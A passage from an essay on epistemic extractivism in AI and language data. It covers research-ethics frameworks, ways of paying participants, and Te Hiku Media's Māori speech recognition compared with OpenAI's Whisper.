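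A storyteller still understands a story that someone else has copied badly. A bad copy harms the community only when people start to rely on it in place of the original, for example when a moderation system removes a group's posts because an annotator misread a word, or when children learn a language from a chatbot that speaks it badly. *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* calls this gradual erasure of local knowledge "epistemic loss" and ties the risk to uncritical use of AI in place of human accounts. The paper argues that this risk exists but does not measure it, and *A dataset without a code book* calls for empirical work on how open data affects data quality. For now, loss of meaning is a reason to keep speakers involved after the recording ends, but it doesn't prove that every copied recording has harmed someone.

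### The time spent explaining

A recording remains after it is copied, but people can't get back an hour of their time. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) uses the term only when privileged people compel marginalized people to explain their own oppression. This work is often painful and takes time away from other things.

Berenstain illustrates the pressure with an imagined Black woman, Amina, whose hair a white stranger touches without asking. Amina tells the stranger to stop, and her white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Amina now faces what Berenstain calls a double bind. She can do the tiring work of explaining, or decline and risk looking like the stereotype of the angry Black woman. If she explains, Ben may doubt her account, which creates a demand for more explanation.

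AI teams can put people in the same position. Suppose a company asks its only trans employee to check every new product for offensive output. She may fear that colleagues will think her difficult if she refuses, and the work may not count towards promotion. Berenstain describes a similar burden at universities, which expect staff of colour to sit on diversity committees and advise students without reward.

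On Berenstain's account, people can learn about an injustice without epistemically exploiting anyone. Someone may freely choose to explain it to them, and privileged people can learn from existing work and teach each other. But when someone had to explain, she holds, that person has still lost time and effort, even if the listener becomes an active ally. This seems right when the explanation was forced, since a good result does not make it voluntary. The concept therefore does not cover a well-paid workshop that people can decline without consequences.

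### Exploitation, appropriation and objectification

A third concept, epistemic objectification, concerns how researchers regard the people they learn from. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes an informant, who tells someone something, from a source of information, whom someone learns from by observation. A guest who says that it is raining is an informant, while a guest who arrives wet, shaking an umbrella, is a source. Treating people as sources is often harmless, as when a doctor takes a pulse. It becomes objectification when someone treats a person only as a source and ignores that the person has questions, reasons and judgements. A team objectifies speakers in this sense if it records thousands of them and never asks what the recordings mean or whether the project makes sense.

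Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separate the three concepts by measuring each as a gap between an ideal and an actual amount. For exploitation, the gap is between a person's fair share of the work of producing knowledge and the larger amount they do. If a fair share is two hours and someone spends ten, the gap is eight hours. For appropriation, the gap is between the credit a person deserves and the credit they get, and for objectification, it is between the agency a person has and the agency a listener recognises. The formulas do not determine what a fair share is, and Quaresmini and colleagues say that the measurements capture only part of the wrong.

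| Concept | What goes wrong | What it captures in extractivism | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic exploitation (Berenstain) | Marginalized people have to explain their oppression to people who do not share it | Unpaid work under pressure | Text or images that researchers scrape without asking anyone to explain anything |
| Epistemic appropriation (Davis) | Ideas spread without their producers, and the powerful get most of the benefit | Lost credit and unequal gains | Loss of control by people who received fair credit and payment |
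| Epistemic objectification | Researchers treat a person only as a source of information | Projects whose contributors have no say in aims or meaning | Unfair division of the money when researchers listened carefully |

Davis's concept can apply to scraped data, since she says that people can contribute without knowing it. She is less concerned with people who are only observed, so a forum post written to explain something is a clearer case than a street photograph.

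A continuing relationship is central to Simpson's account, but none of these concepts requires one. A team could pay contributors, credit them, take their judgements seriously and never speak to them again. This is hard to condemn unless the contributors had reason to expect more or will have to live with what the team built.

### Open data, common languages and free tools

The general case for open data is strong. Once a dataset exists, sharing it with another user costs almost nothing, so a fee or restriction can prevent uses that would have harmed nobody. Open data lets other researchers check results, gives small teams something to work with, and spares communities from answering the same questions repeatedly. Speakers of a neglected language may gain most, because their language has few datasets.

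Chatikobo, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) accept that open science promises to democratise knowledge, but warn that it can make marginalised people more vulnerable. *Philosophy of Open Science* argues that policies that equate openness with sharing resources may worsen epistemic injustice, and that openness should instead mean building well-judged connections between groups that work in different ways. Landström (2024), in *On epistemic extractivism and the ethics of data-sharing*, studied an international social science project from the inside and argues that sharing data can become extractivist. One project cannot show how common this problem is, but it shows that a team can face it even while following good scientific practice.

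The arguments for open data still give contributors a reason to choose openness and researchers a reason to recommend it, but they do not entitle researchers to make that choice for contributors. They also do not affect whether contributors should receive pay or credit, since a team can pay people generously for recordings and then publish the recordings free of charge.

Most of the claims above do not depend on owning a language, which nobody does. No group can charge outsiders for learning Hausa or forbid a linguist to describe its grammar, and a community that claimed such a power would threaten its own members' freedom to speak as they like. But translators are owed a fee for their work even though they don't own the languages they translate, and speakers who record or annotate can likewise ask for payment, credit and a say in how others use their work. A company does not own the language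 either, so the lack of an owner gives it no special right to profit from the recordings.

A free tool can be a substantial return. In the invented example, if the company gave the transcription service free to 2,000 speakers who would each have paid $50 for it, they would receive something worth $100,000, twenty times their gain from the original deal. Some communities might sensibly prefer this to cash. The argument holds only if people want the tool, can use it and keep access to it, and the company alone cannot establish that they want it.

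A sceptic may still say that the term is broad enough to condemn all research, since nearly every study of people brings its author some benefit and leaves most participants with little. A historian who uses a company's own files to expose its crimes takes knowledge without consent, builds a career on it and gives nothing back, yet she has done nothing wrong. An account of extractivism therefore has to consider power as well as consent, as Davis and Berenstain do by limiting their concepts to marginalized people. *Epistemic Extractivism in Engaged Urban and Housing Research*, which draws on work by academics with housing activists, adds that the danger depends less on how much data researchers take than on reciprocity, accountability and their agreements with participants. By that standard, a large archive that the community helps to run may be less extractive than a short survey.

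The objection does succeed against looser uses of the word. A geoscientist writing for Social Science Space recalls collecting sand from an inhabited landscape, largely ignoring the people who lived there, and flying it 8,000 kilometres to a British university. The sand was listed in the paperwork as having no economic value, but the data from it was valuable to science, and the team did not share it with the residents. The geoscientist calls this thoughtless, which seems the right word. The residents could fairly have expected the team to ask them first and tell them the results, but the team had not taken any of their knowledge.

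## What counts as a fair return, and who decides?

The residents whose sand the geoscientist took might have wanted the results, a fee or no collecting at all. Supporters of community-defined benefit think the community, rather than researchers or funders, should make this choice. No single code contains the whole standard, which draws on medical ethics, Indigenous data governance, social research and recent guidance for AI developers. These sources differ on who has the final say.

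### Justice in the Belmont Report

The Belmont Report, published by a US national commission in 1979, sets out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and increase benefit. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

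The commission had medical abuses in mind. In the nineteenth century, researchers mostly used poor hospital patients as subjects, while private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld an effective treatment long after it was generally available. The commission concluded that researchers should not choose a group because it is easy to reach or manipulate. It also said that treatments developed with public money should not go only to people who can afford them, and that researchers should not rely heavily on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

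These rules apply easily to AI. A public university that records speakers of a small language for a service they cannot afford repeats the pattern the commission condemned. McKee (2023) also applies the justice principle to AI in *Human Participants in AI Research*. Like Birhane and colleagues, McKee warns that a better system can harm the people in its data, for example when police use it to predict crime.

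The commission did not choose between the five accepted ways it listed to divide benefits: equally, or according to need, effort, contribution to society or merit. It allowed new knowledge that benefits society to count in a study's favour, and it left investigators and review committees to weigh risks and benefits. Individuals may refuse to take part, but a project can meet the commission's requirements while offering a community something that nobody there asked for. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, suggests "co-partnership", in which communities help set the research agenda, as a possible future addition to AI research ethics, but he does not include it in his four principles.

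### The CARE Principles

The CARE Principles give communities a much larger role, but they cover only Indigenous peoples. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an exchange for Arctic knowledge and data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them the next year.

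The alliance wanted to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. The Australian Research Data Commons' *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* describes a "clear deficit" in FAIR on Indigenous rights. A set of recordings can meet all four FAIR requirements even if the speakers never agreed to its release.

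Under the CARE principles, collective benefit covers inclusive development, better government and fair outcomes. Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples should have the data they need to govern themselves and should also govern data about them. UMass Open Scholarship's *Indigenous Data Governance* says this includes how data represent their lands, resources and knowledge. Responsibility asks people who work with the data to build good relationships, help communities gain skills and support Indigenous languages and worldviews. Ethics concerns harm, justice and future use. A university that recorded an Indigenous language under these principles would have to not only pay the speakers but also accept the people's decisions about who may use the recordings, including for unplanned purposes.

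CARE is a minimum. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) asks researchers to follow a people's own rules wherever they exist. Its examples include the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP), which are older than CARE and helped to shape it, and the Karuk Tribe's policy on collaborative research in the United States. To comply, a team therefore has to find out which rules apply to the people it wants to work with, as well as reading the four principles. Communities without their own rules can use CARE as a starting point. The alliance wants researchers to apply CARE to data they already hold as well as to new data.

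The CARE principles let communities choose the benefit, so they do not fix its size or form. This does little to help a community with a weak bargaining position. The alliance describes CARE as high-level guidance, so a team that ignores it may face no penalty unless a funder, government or community has made it binding.

The alliance mentions proposals to extend CARE to genetic research on Roma people in Europe and to data about people caught up in war. UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* also treats the emphasis on benefit, responsibility and control as relevant beyond Indigenous data. Collective benefit is easier to extend than authority to control, which needs somebody to exercise it. Many Indigenous peoples have a government or council that can do so, but people who share a disability or a sexual identity seldom have one body that they all recognise, which makes disputes over representation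 more likely.

### What community organisations ask for

Complaints from Quebec show what can happen when nobody agrees on a return in advance. *Resisting Scientific Extractivism* (Godrie, 2025) draws on ten half-day seminars with staff and members of 30 Montreal organisations that deal with poverty and social exclusion, and on a later project with ten organisations in Sherbrooke. These organisations free up staff to read documents, find interviewees and attend meetings, often for little or no money. The results can take five years to arrive, or never arrive. Some appear in journals that the organisations cannot access, or in English when the members read French. Others are full of jargon and make no practical recommendations. When an organisation campaigns on the findings, the academics may not support it.

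Godrie, a sociologist at the Université de Sherbrooke, says that these groups mainly want less poverty, for example through higher welfare payments and social housing, rather than more knowledge about it. A team that offers them "a better understanding" is therefore offering what academics value most.

He proposes that researchers negotiate expectations before a project starts, discuss who will own the material, credit ideas from informal conversations and present findings together with community members. He also wants both sides to consider not publishing "fragile" knowledge that institutions might absorb or use to do harm. This last proposal needs limits. Homeless people have good reason to keep their sleeping places out of a journal, but an organisation has a weaker case for suppressing evidence that its programme fails, because the people who depend on the programme would want to know.

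Research can also help a community that had no part in designing it. Godrie says that conventional, largely extractive studies strengthened alternative mental health organisations in Quebec and supported former patients' criticism of psychiatry. Some organisations accept one-sided research because a study may impress their funders. Others keep blacklists of academics, interview those who approach them or ask them to volunteer first. Godrie says the complaints are frequent but doesn't count them. His evidence comes from people connected to organisations, so it may miss people who belong to none.

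### Guidance for AI research

Recent guidance for AI researchers adds that people want different things in return. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 meeting of 53 people, about half of them computing scholars and the rest people who belonged to or spoke for communities that AI systems seriously affect. The organisers recommend that researchers ask each partner which "currency" they value and never expect free labour. For most people this currency will be money, but some may want privacy or authorship as well or instead. Participants also said that communities often already know how a system harms them and need money to address the harm rather than another study to identify it.

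At the meeting, participants described how researchers had named one organisation as a collaborator in a funding proposal without ever contacting it. One participant had spent unpaid hours reviewing a paper about sex workers and explaining the harm it could do, then saw it published with none of the suggested changes. The organisers therefore want projects to agree in advance on what happens if someone breaks the terms. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute remarks to them, which probably made them franker but makes their stories impossible to check.

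*COACT*, by Petti, Claus and colleagues, offers a roadmap for language AI with five stages: planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. Its most important requirement is that the people involved decide together before development, by vote or consensus, whether to build anything at all. They should also agree, preferably in writing and in a suitable language, on who owns the data. The community should have access to the data and keep control over their use. The team should plan early how to pay for maintenance and offer local people the training to take over.

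The roadmap gives the community less power than it first appears to, because Petti and colleagues want all relevant "stakeholders" to share the decisions, including governments, businesses and international organisations. These other stakeholders could overrule a community on how it should benefit. Petti and colleagues based the roadmap on publications in English and their own experience, and did not test whether projects that follow it turn out better.

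The sources can agree that a community should benefit and still disagree about who decides what the benefit is.

| Source | Who should benefit | Who decides what the benefit is |
|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | People who bear the burdens of research, and society | Mostly investigators and review committees |
| CARE Principles | Indigenous peoples | Indigenous peoples, under their own rules where these exist |
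| Godrie | Marginalized communities and their organisations | Communities and academics, by negotiation |
| Venkatasubramanian and colleagues | People whom AI systems affect | Communities define solutions, and each partner names a currency |
| Petti and colleagues | Intended users, especially speakers of neglected languages | All stakeholders jointly |

Only CARE clearly gives the community the final decision. The others rely on researchers to consult, negotiate or share decisions in good faith. Negotiation still has an advantage when a community wants something a team cannot provide, because the team can say so before anyone spends time on the project.

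### What can researchers give back?

| Form of return | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Money | People can spend it on whatever they need | It may reach only those who took part, and it usually stops when the project does |
| Tools | They can help people who never took part | They fail if nobody wants, maintains or can reach them |
| Skills | People can run the next project themselves | Training takes time, and may not lead to work |
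| Jobs | They bring steady income and influence inside the project | They reach few people and may end with the grant |
| Authorship | It gives credit that helps an academic career | It may be worthless outside universities, and naming people can endanger them |
| Copies of data | The community can use and archive its own material | Other copies stay in use, and safe storage costs money |
| Control | The community can allow or forbid later uses | Someone has to do the deciding, and copies may already be elsewhere |
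| The right to refuse | It can stop a harmful project before it starts | It brings no income, and poor communities may not be able to afford it |

Money is often the best return because people can spend it on what they choose, whereas a community cannot exchange a transcription tool for a clinic. But payment does not give anyone control over what happens to the recordings, and no return listed in the table amounts by itself to the continuing relationship that Simpson calls reciprocity.

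Jobs can combine several of these returns. A participant at the 2023 meeting praised AASPIRE, a US partnership between academics and autistic people, for giving autistic people secure work and decision-making power and for starting from their questions. The participant knew of no other equal partnership among university-based disability advocacy projects, and thought even AASPIRE had clear limitations.

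### How much should researchers pay?

Many AI researchers do not report whether they paid the people they collected data from. McKee estimated that about 9 per cent of papers at two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 collected new data from people, and that only 24.6 per cent of those papers reported payment. He used a language model to read the papers, so the figures are approximate. Some researchers may also have paid people without reporting it.

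Research ethicists commonly discuss three models of payment. Under the market model, researchers offer as much as they need to recruit enough people. Under the wage model, they pay the hourly rate for similar work. Under the reimbursement model, they cover only costs such as bus fares. Suppose a speaker spends $4 on fares to attend a two-hour recording session, and similar work pays $6 an hour. Reimbursement would be $4 and a wage would be $12, plus the fare if the researchers cover it. The market price might be $8 where many people need work and $60 where a language has only a few speakers left.

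The market model can reward rare knowledge, but it pays least to people who have no better option. The wage model treats everyone alike, but it may pay an expert storyteller as an unskilled worker. Reimbursement removes money as a motive, but salaried researchers then get other people's time for nothing. *I Participate, Therefore We Benefit* (Farao, van Riel and colleagues, 2026) describes a further option, the honorarium, a token payment for expertise offered voluntarily.

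McKee prefers hourly pay, because researchers often misjudge how long a task will take. He recommends a living wage instead of the legal minimum, and a bonus if a session runs long. He cites a study in which the median worker on a popular online platform earned $2 an hour. Workers on these platforms also spend time searching for tasks and reading instructions.

Ethics committees worry about paying too much as well as too little. The Belmont commission defined undue influence as an excessive or improper reward that makes someone comply, and warned that an ordinary payment may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. Someone who badly needs money might ignore a risk to get it. Many committees respond by keeping payments low, which Farao and colleagues call "payment conservatism". The people who most need money then receive little for their time.

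This worry is strongest when the research itself is dangerous. A large fee for testing a new drug may tempt someone to ignore the chance of injury, but recording a story for an hour is seldom dangerous in itself. The main risk comes later, if someone clones the speaker's voice or uses it to identify them. Researchers can reduce that risk by restricting later use and deleting recordings on request, but not by paying less.

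Farao and colleagues also say that payment risks becoming coercive when poverty leaves people no real choice. By the commission's definition, however, coercion requires a threat, and an offer of paid work is not one. Exploitation is the better word, because it occurs when one side takes advantage of the other's poverty to give little in return. Higher pay makes exploitation less likely.

### What Cape Town researchers learned from their own payments

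Farao and colleagues, nine researchers from a Cape Town laboratory that designs technology with low-income communities, examined how they had paid people in three South African communities and one in Ghana. They used collective autoethnography, a method in which researchers use their own experiences as evidence. They wrote individual reflections, met ten times over three months to compare and code their notes, and turned the notes into short accounts of difficult moments. They judged these accounts by Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people are human through their relationships with others.

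Researchers on a project about the health of mothers and children paid each participant 100 rand (about $7 by their conversion), plus 50 rand for transport. In rural Ga-Dikgale, where they put monthly income at 1,250 rand, the 100 rand was 8 per cent of that. Some interviews were short and the answers terse, and the researchers began to wonder whether some people had come only for the money. They now think that was the wrong question. They recommend paying people for coming, whatever they say, and treating a poor interview as a reason to re-examine the researchers' methods.

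Payment also made people depend on the research. In Ocean View, a township in Cape Town, a local organiser kept recruiting the same people, many of them unemployed, because they were free to attend. Several residents asked whether the project would lead to jobs. When a researcher in Sweetwaters fell ill and postponed a workshop, one participant objected that they had planned around the date and expected the money. The researchers recommend budgeting to pay people for cancelled sessions and creating lasting roles for community members. Paying for cancelled sessions is a good rule even for teams that reject the philosophy, since someone who has kept a day free has already lost the chance of other work.

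Equal payments can leave participants with unequal amounts after expenses. Some women in Ocean View spent much of their workshop payment on childcare, so the researchers added a childcare allowance. Other participants called this unfair because they had arranged for relatives to help. Then one woman asked for the allowance so she could pay a family member. The researchers now favour free professional childcare at every workshop. This removes a cost of taking part without requiring researchers to judge each family's arrangements, though some mothers may still trust a relative more than a stranger.

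The researchers' alternatives to cash are less convincing. When they worked with volunteers on a community radio programme, they stopped paying by the hour and joined the team as volunteers, but they admit that they stood to gain publications and degrees from the project. In Nyire, a Ghanaian community of more than 2,000 people, they could not afford to pay everyone they interviewed, so they offered to teach literacy and mathematics at an understaffed school during their stay of nearly two months. The pupils benefited, but interviewees without children at the school may have gained nothing. The community accepted this return, but the researchers had chosen it before putting it to community leaders.

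The question of who decides is hardest when people want cash and researchers think a shared asset would be better. Farao and colleagues ask what right they would have to insist on a community-owned data server, but they also worry that meeting every request for money would deepen dependence. If communities are to define the benefit, they should usually get cash when they ask for it. Researchers can point out the long-term drawbacks, but people who need food this month know their own situation better. A shared fund also carries risks. Farao and colleagues cite research on African carbon markets, where a local leader sometimes controlled the community's money with little oversight.

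The paper ends with ten principles for researchers, institutions and conferences. Researchers should agree the terms of exchange with the community, funders should pay for long-term community projects, and authors should state in their papers how they set payments and who took part in the decision. Stating this would take little effort and would begin to fix the gap in reporting that McKee found. The study reports what researchers remember and conclude, so it does not show that the principles work. Farao and colleagues say future work should ask participants whether they experience these practices as dignified and fair.

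### Guided tours in Arnhem Land

A project in northern Australia shows how local people can change a researcher's plans. Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist at Charles Darwin University, had worked for decades on technology for endangered languages. In 2017 he came to Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in Arnhem Land, to support language work in a school and an Indigenous ranger programme. The main language of West Arnhem, Kunwinjku, has about 2,000 speakers.

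In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird recounts how he once tried to call Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger and Bird's main language teacher, away from his duties to do "language work". The rangers burst out laughing. The Kunwinjku word Bird had used for work refers to ceremonial labour that honours ancestors, and by extension to physical labour, whereas sitting with notebooks and drinking tea counted as time off.

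Bird then noticed that residents already gave guided tours to visitors, partly to keep them safe and away from sacred sites. He asked Guymala to show him around and recorded the tour, which gave him a lesson in Kunwinjku. Guymala next wanted to swap roles, so that he could record Bird's descriptions on his own phone. He wanted to give tours in Australian English, which carries more prestige than Aboriginal English, so he asked Bird to speak it and got the lesson he wanted.

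Eight people, seven men and one woman, later recorded tours with Bird. Each followed the same route and stopped at the same 18 places, including a spring, the school garden and the founder's grave. The tours produced 1 hour, 40 minutes and 53 seconds of recorded speech. A senior elder approved the route, and Bird paid the standard rate for cultural work. He asked the guides not to reveal secret knowledge and told them they could stop at any time. One man repeated his tour at his own request.

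Bird says that everyone was eager to take part, whereas people had stayed away from some of his earlier activities. Many liked not having to write, since a new standard spelling had made people afraid of mistakes. The recordings are for use only in the community, and they make full sense only to someone standing in the right place. Newcomers have to ask residents about what they hear, as Bird intended.

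Bird counts about 500 languages supported by institutions such as schools and standard writing, and about 6,500 that are mainly oral. Speakers of oral languages usually deal with outsiders in a shared "contact" language, such as a local variety of English. He argues that speech recognition and machine translation should serve the contact languages, and that technology for oral languages should help people learn from one another. This would spare small communities many requests for data. But some speakers may want machines to understand their own language, and people in one settlement cannot answer for them. By Bird's own reasoning, researchers have to ask people in each place what they want.

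He acknowledges that other researchers cannot reproduce the work or apply it at scale, and that he was presenting a closed dataset at a conference whose theme was open data. The evidence is also his own account of one small settlement, where he had spent long periods and everyone knew him. His guides may have been too polite to complain, and a team visiting for a month could not expect the same trust.

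### Five questions for judging a project

The following list combines what the sources above ask for, though none of them sets out the list itself. The Arnhem Land tours serve as a test case.

1. Who set the aim? It matters whether the community could have changed the aim or rejected the project. Bird proposed the recordings, but he built on a local custom, and an elder supervised his work. The recordings were mainly for newcomers, whereas the elders' stated worry was that younger people were losing Kunwinjku vocabulary.

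2. What came back? The answer should name particular things and people, and include what the researchers gained. The guides received pay, and Guymala also got his English lesson. Bird learned some of the language and published a paper.

3. Who chose it? A community that accepts the only offer has not defined the benefit. The guides chose what to teach, and Guymala asked for his lesson, but Bird describes no wider discussion of what the settlement might want in return.

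4. Who controls later use? A promise not to share data is weaker than a community's power to decide. Bird restricted the recordings to Kabulwarnamyo, but does not say who would decide if someone asked to use them elsewhere.

5. Did it arrive? A project plan is not evidence of this, and researchers may need to check again after the funding ends. Bird told the guides that he would put the recordings on phones for newcomers, but he does not report how many newcomers have used them.

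## What have speech projects returned to speakers of Indigenous languages?

Bird did not make his recordings to train software, but other projects have used Indigenous speech to do so. Te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand, offers the clearest comparison because a Māori radio station and an American AI company have both built software that transcribes it. The language is recovering from a long attempt to replace it with English. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports about 71,000 highly proficient speakers. Many other people are learning the language, and they may copy the mistakes of any software they learn from.

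### Te Hiku Media's ten-day campaign

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five tribes, or iwi. It describes its speech project in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022). The station had long recorded interviews with native-speaking elders, mainly to share the region's own way of speaking. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station to begin its digital work. Staff later digitised thousands of hours of tape and found that transcribing it by hand took too long, so they sought public money to teach computers Māori, which they won in 2018.

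The software needed recordings with matching text. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, a total of 310 hours, or about seven and a half minutes per person. Te Hiku promised to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians, and told contributors "you still own your audio". Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it.

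The team used the recordings to adapt a free speech model from the Mozilla Foundation, and later versions use free software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Te Hiku does not release its own data openly. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so open release would mainly help others. Open release would also break the promise of guardianship under which volunteers gave their voices. A critic could call it one-sided to use free software while withholding data, but Mozilla and NVIDIA chose to publish their code.

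Te Hiku built Kaituhi, an online tool that transcribes Māori audio, and the first synthetic Māori voice. It also runs an app that brings together the country's tribal media stations, each of which controls its own content. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among the results, along with software that gives learners instant feedback on pronunciation. Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry of Māori development, reports that Te Hiku was keen to find a solution for Geneva, who communicates through an assistive device but could not do so in Māori.

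Researchers usually judge transcription by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and it adopted a newer type of model.

Te Hiku does not release a speech recognition model on its error rate alone. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, although people still write the "wh". *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that had a better error rate but spelled such words inconsistently. For example, it turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Te Hiku's language specialists held the model back,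 whereas a company that looked only at the error rate could easily have released it. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of varied regional speech and over 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech.

### OpenAI's Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, a free model that transcribes dozens of languages, in September 2022. It trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Māori made up only 0.2 per cent of the total, but that was more than four times the audio Te Hiku gathered in ten days. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), thanks the "millions of people" involved in creating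 the data, but OpenAI scraped their audio, so they had no say in its use.

The model did poorly on Māori. On the FLEURS test, the best version had an error rate of 38.5 per cent in Māori, compared with 4.2 per cent in English. The smallest version's error rate in Māori was 94.5 per cent, and the medium version did worse than the small one (77.8 against 59.5 per cent). OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed rules for tidying up English text before scoring, but applied a basic set to all other languages because, they said, they did not know enough about every language to write suitable rules.

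Removing Māori from Whisper proved impractical. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a public discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used and retraining Whisper without that data. Someone replied that only OpenAI could retrain the model because only OpenAI held the training data, and suggested a setting that stops Whisper from selecting Māori as its output language. That setting would affect only the copy it was applied to and would not undo the training.

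### Te Hiku's objections

In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Te Hiku's Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) call one model's ability to transcribe many languages "ground-breaking", but their objection concerns permission. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where OpenAI and the makers of FLEURS got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build on it and open-source the result. Mahelona wrote on Hugging Face that Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how the companies had obtained it, not to receive a copy.

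Te Hiku's history with other companies helps explain the suspicion. According to ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings soon after Te Hiku's recording app appeared, and the Te Hiku team saw this as data theft. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Jones said Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks their language.

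The objections to FLEURS are about quality. Its makers took 2,009 sentences from an older collection, in which professional translators had put passages from Wikipedia into 101 languages, and recorded people reading them aloud. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori version as they would a student's work. They found that:

- The sentences do not reflect a Māori view of the world. Only four mention Māori people, and all four are about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.
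- The translator chose odd words, such as *taumaha* for heavy traffic, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy.
- Many sentences contain beginners' grammar or follow English structure, and macrons, the marks that show long vowels, are often wrong.
- Only four people appear to speak in the recordings, and two of them pronounce Māori poorly.

They also found that speakers sometimes misread the sentences. In one 15-word passage, the speaker gets five words wrong, so a system that transcribed the speech exactly would have an error rate of 33 per cent. Some of Whisper's errors on FLEURS may therefore come from flaws in the test. Hugging Face replied that OpenAI used FLEURS only to test Whisper, so these mistakes did not enter its training.

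Te Hiku made its own test, Te Taumata, from radio interviews, meetings and other natural speech. One part features four native speakers born before 1930, whose families spoke little English at home.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

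Te Taumata also includes New Zealand English and mixed speech, so the vocabulary counts are not quite comparable. It is a better test of how people talk, though Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the speech of the far north. As Te Hiku's model improved on the oldest speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS lacks speech of that kind. The model may instead, or also, have lost some skill with formal speech read aloud.

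Te Hiku does not share the test because it wants to protect the community's control over its data. This is consistent with its promise, but it prevents outsiders from checking the fall to 10 per cent. A trusted partner could check it without anyone publishing the recordings. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which the university's sound archive is working with Te Hiku to explore AI transcription.

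### Does a free model serve speakers anyway?

Supporters of Whisper can reply that a free model serves Māori speakers too, since anyone can download and adapt it without asking OpenAI or Te Hiku. One developer trained the small version further on the Māori part of FLEURS, and the model's Hugging Face page, *Whisper Small Maori*, lists an error rate of 30.5 per cent, about half what OpenAI reported for that size. Te Hiku also adapted Whisper as an experiment and cut the model's errors significantly, according to Best of AI's summary of Te Hiku's post, but said it would not use such a model in its own service. Jones accepts that generative AI tools can help revive Indigenous languages.

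This reply has some merit, because a speaker whose dialect or purpose is not a priority for Te Hiku may get more from a model they can use without anyone's permission. But in 2022 the best version of Whisper got more than a third of Māori words wrong on a test of people reading aloud, so it was not much use for transcription as it stood. Most speakers lack the skills to improve it, and the developer who used FLEURS probably taught the model some of the mistakes that Te Hiku's specialists had found. OpenAI also decided alone what to take and what to give.

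Mahelona wrote in 2022 slides that big technology companies did not yet care about Māori. *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026) reports that by May 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all write fluent standard Māori. The argument that free or cheap tools benefit speakers is therefore stronger now than it was in 2022, because the tools work better. But better quality does not answer the complaint about consent. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports that Māori experts still warn that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections.

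The University of Auckland is also developing a te reo Māori pronunciation tool in partnership with Te Hiku, according to the university's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025).

### A voice for Waikato and Maniapoto

Te Hiku's synthetic voice speaks a northern dialect. The project brief for the University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* raises the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto, further south, wanted their own voices. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the university with ties to both iwi, wanted young people to grow up hearing technology speak their own dialect. He supervised Kingsley Eng, the master's student who built the project's voice.

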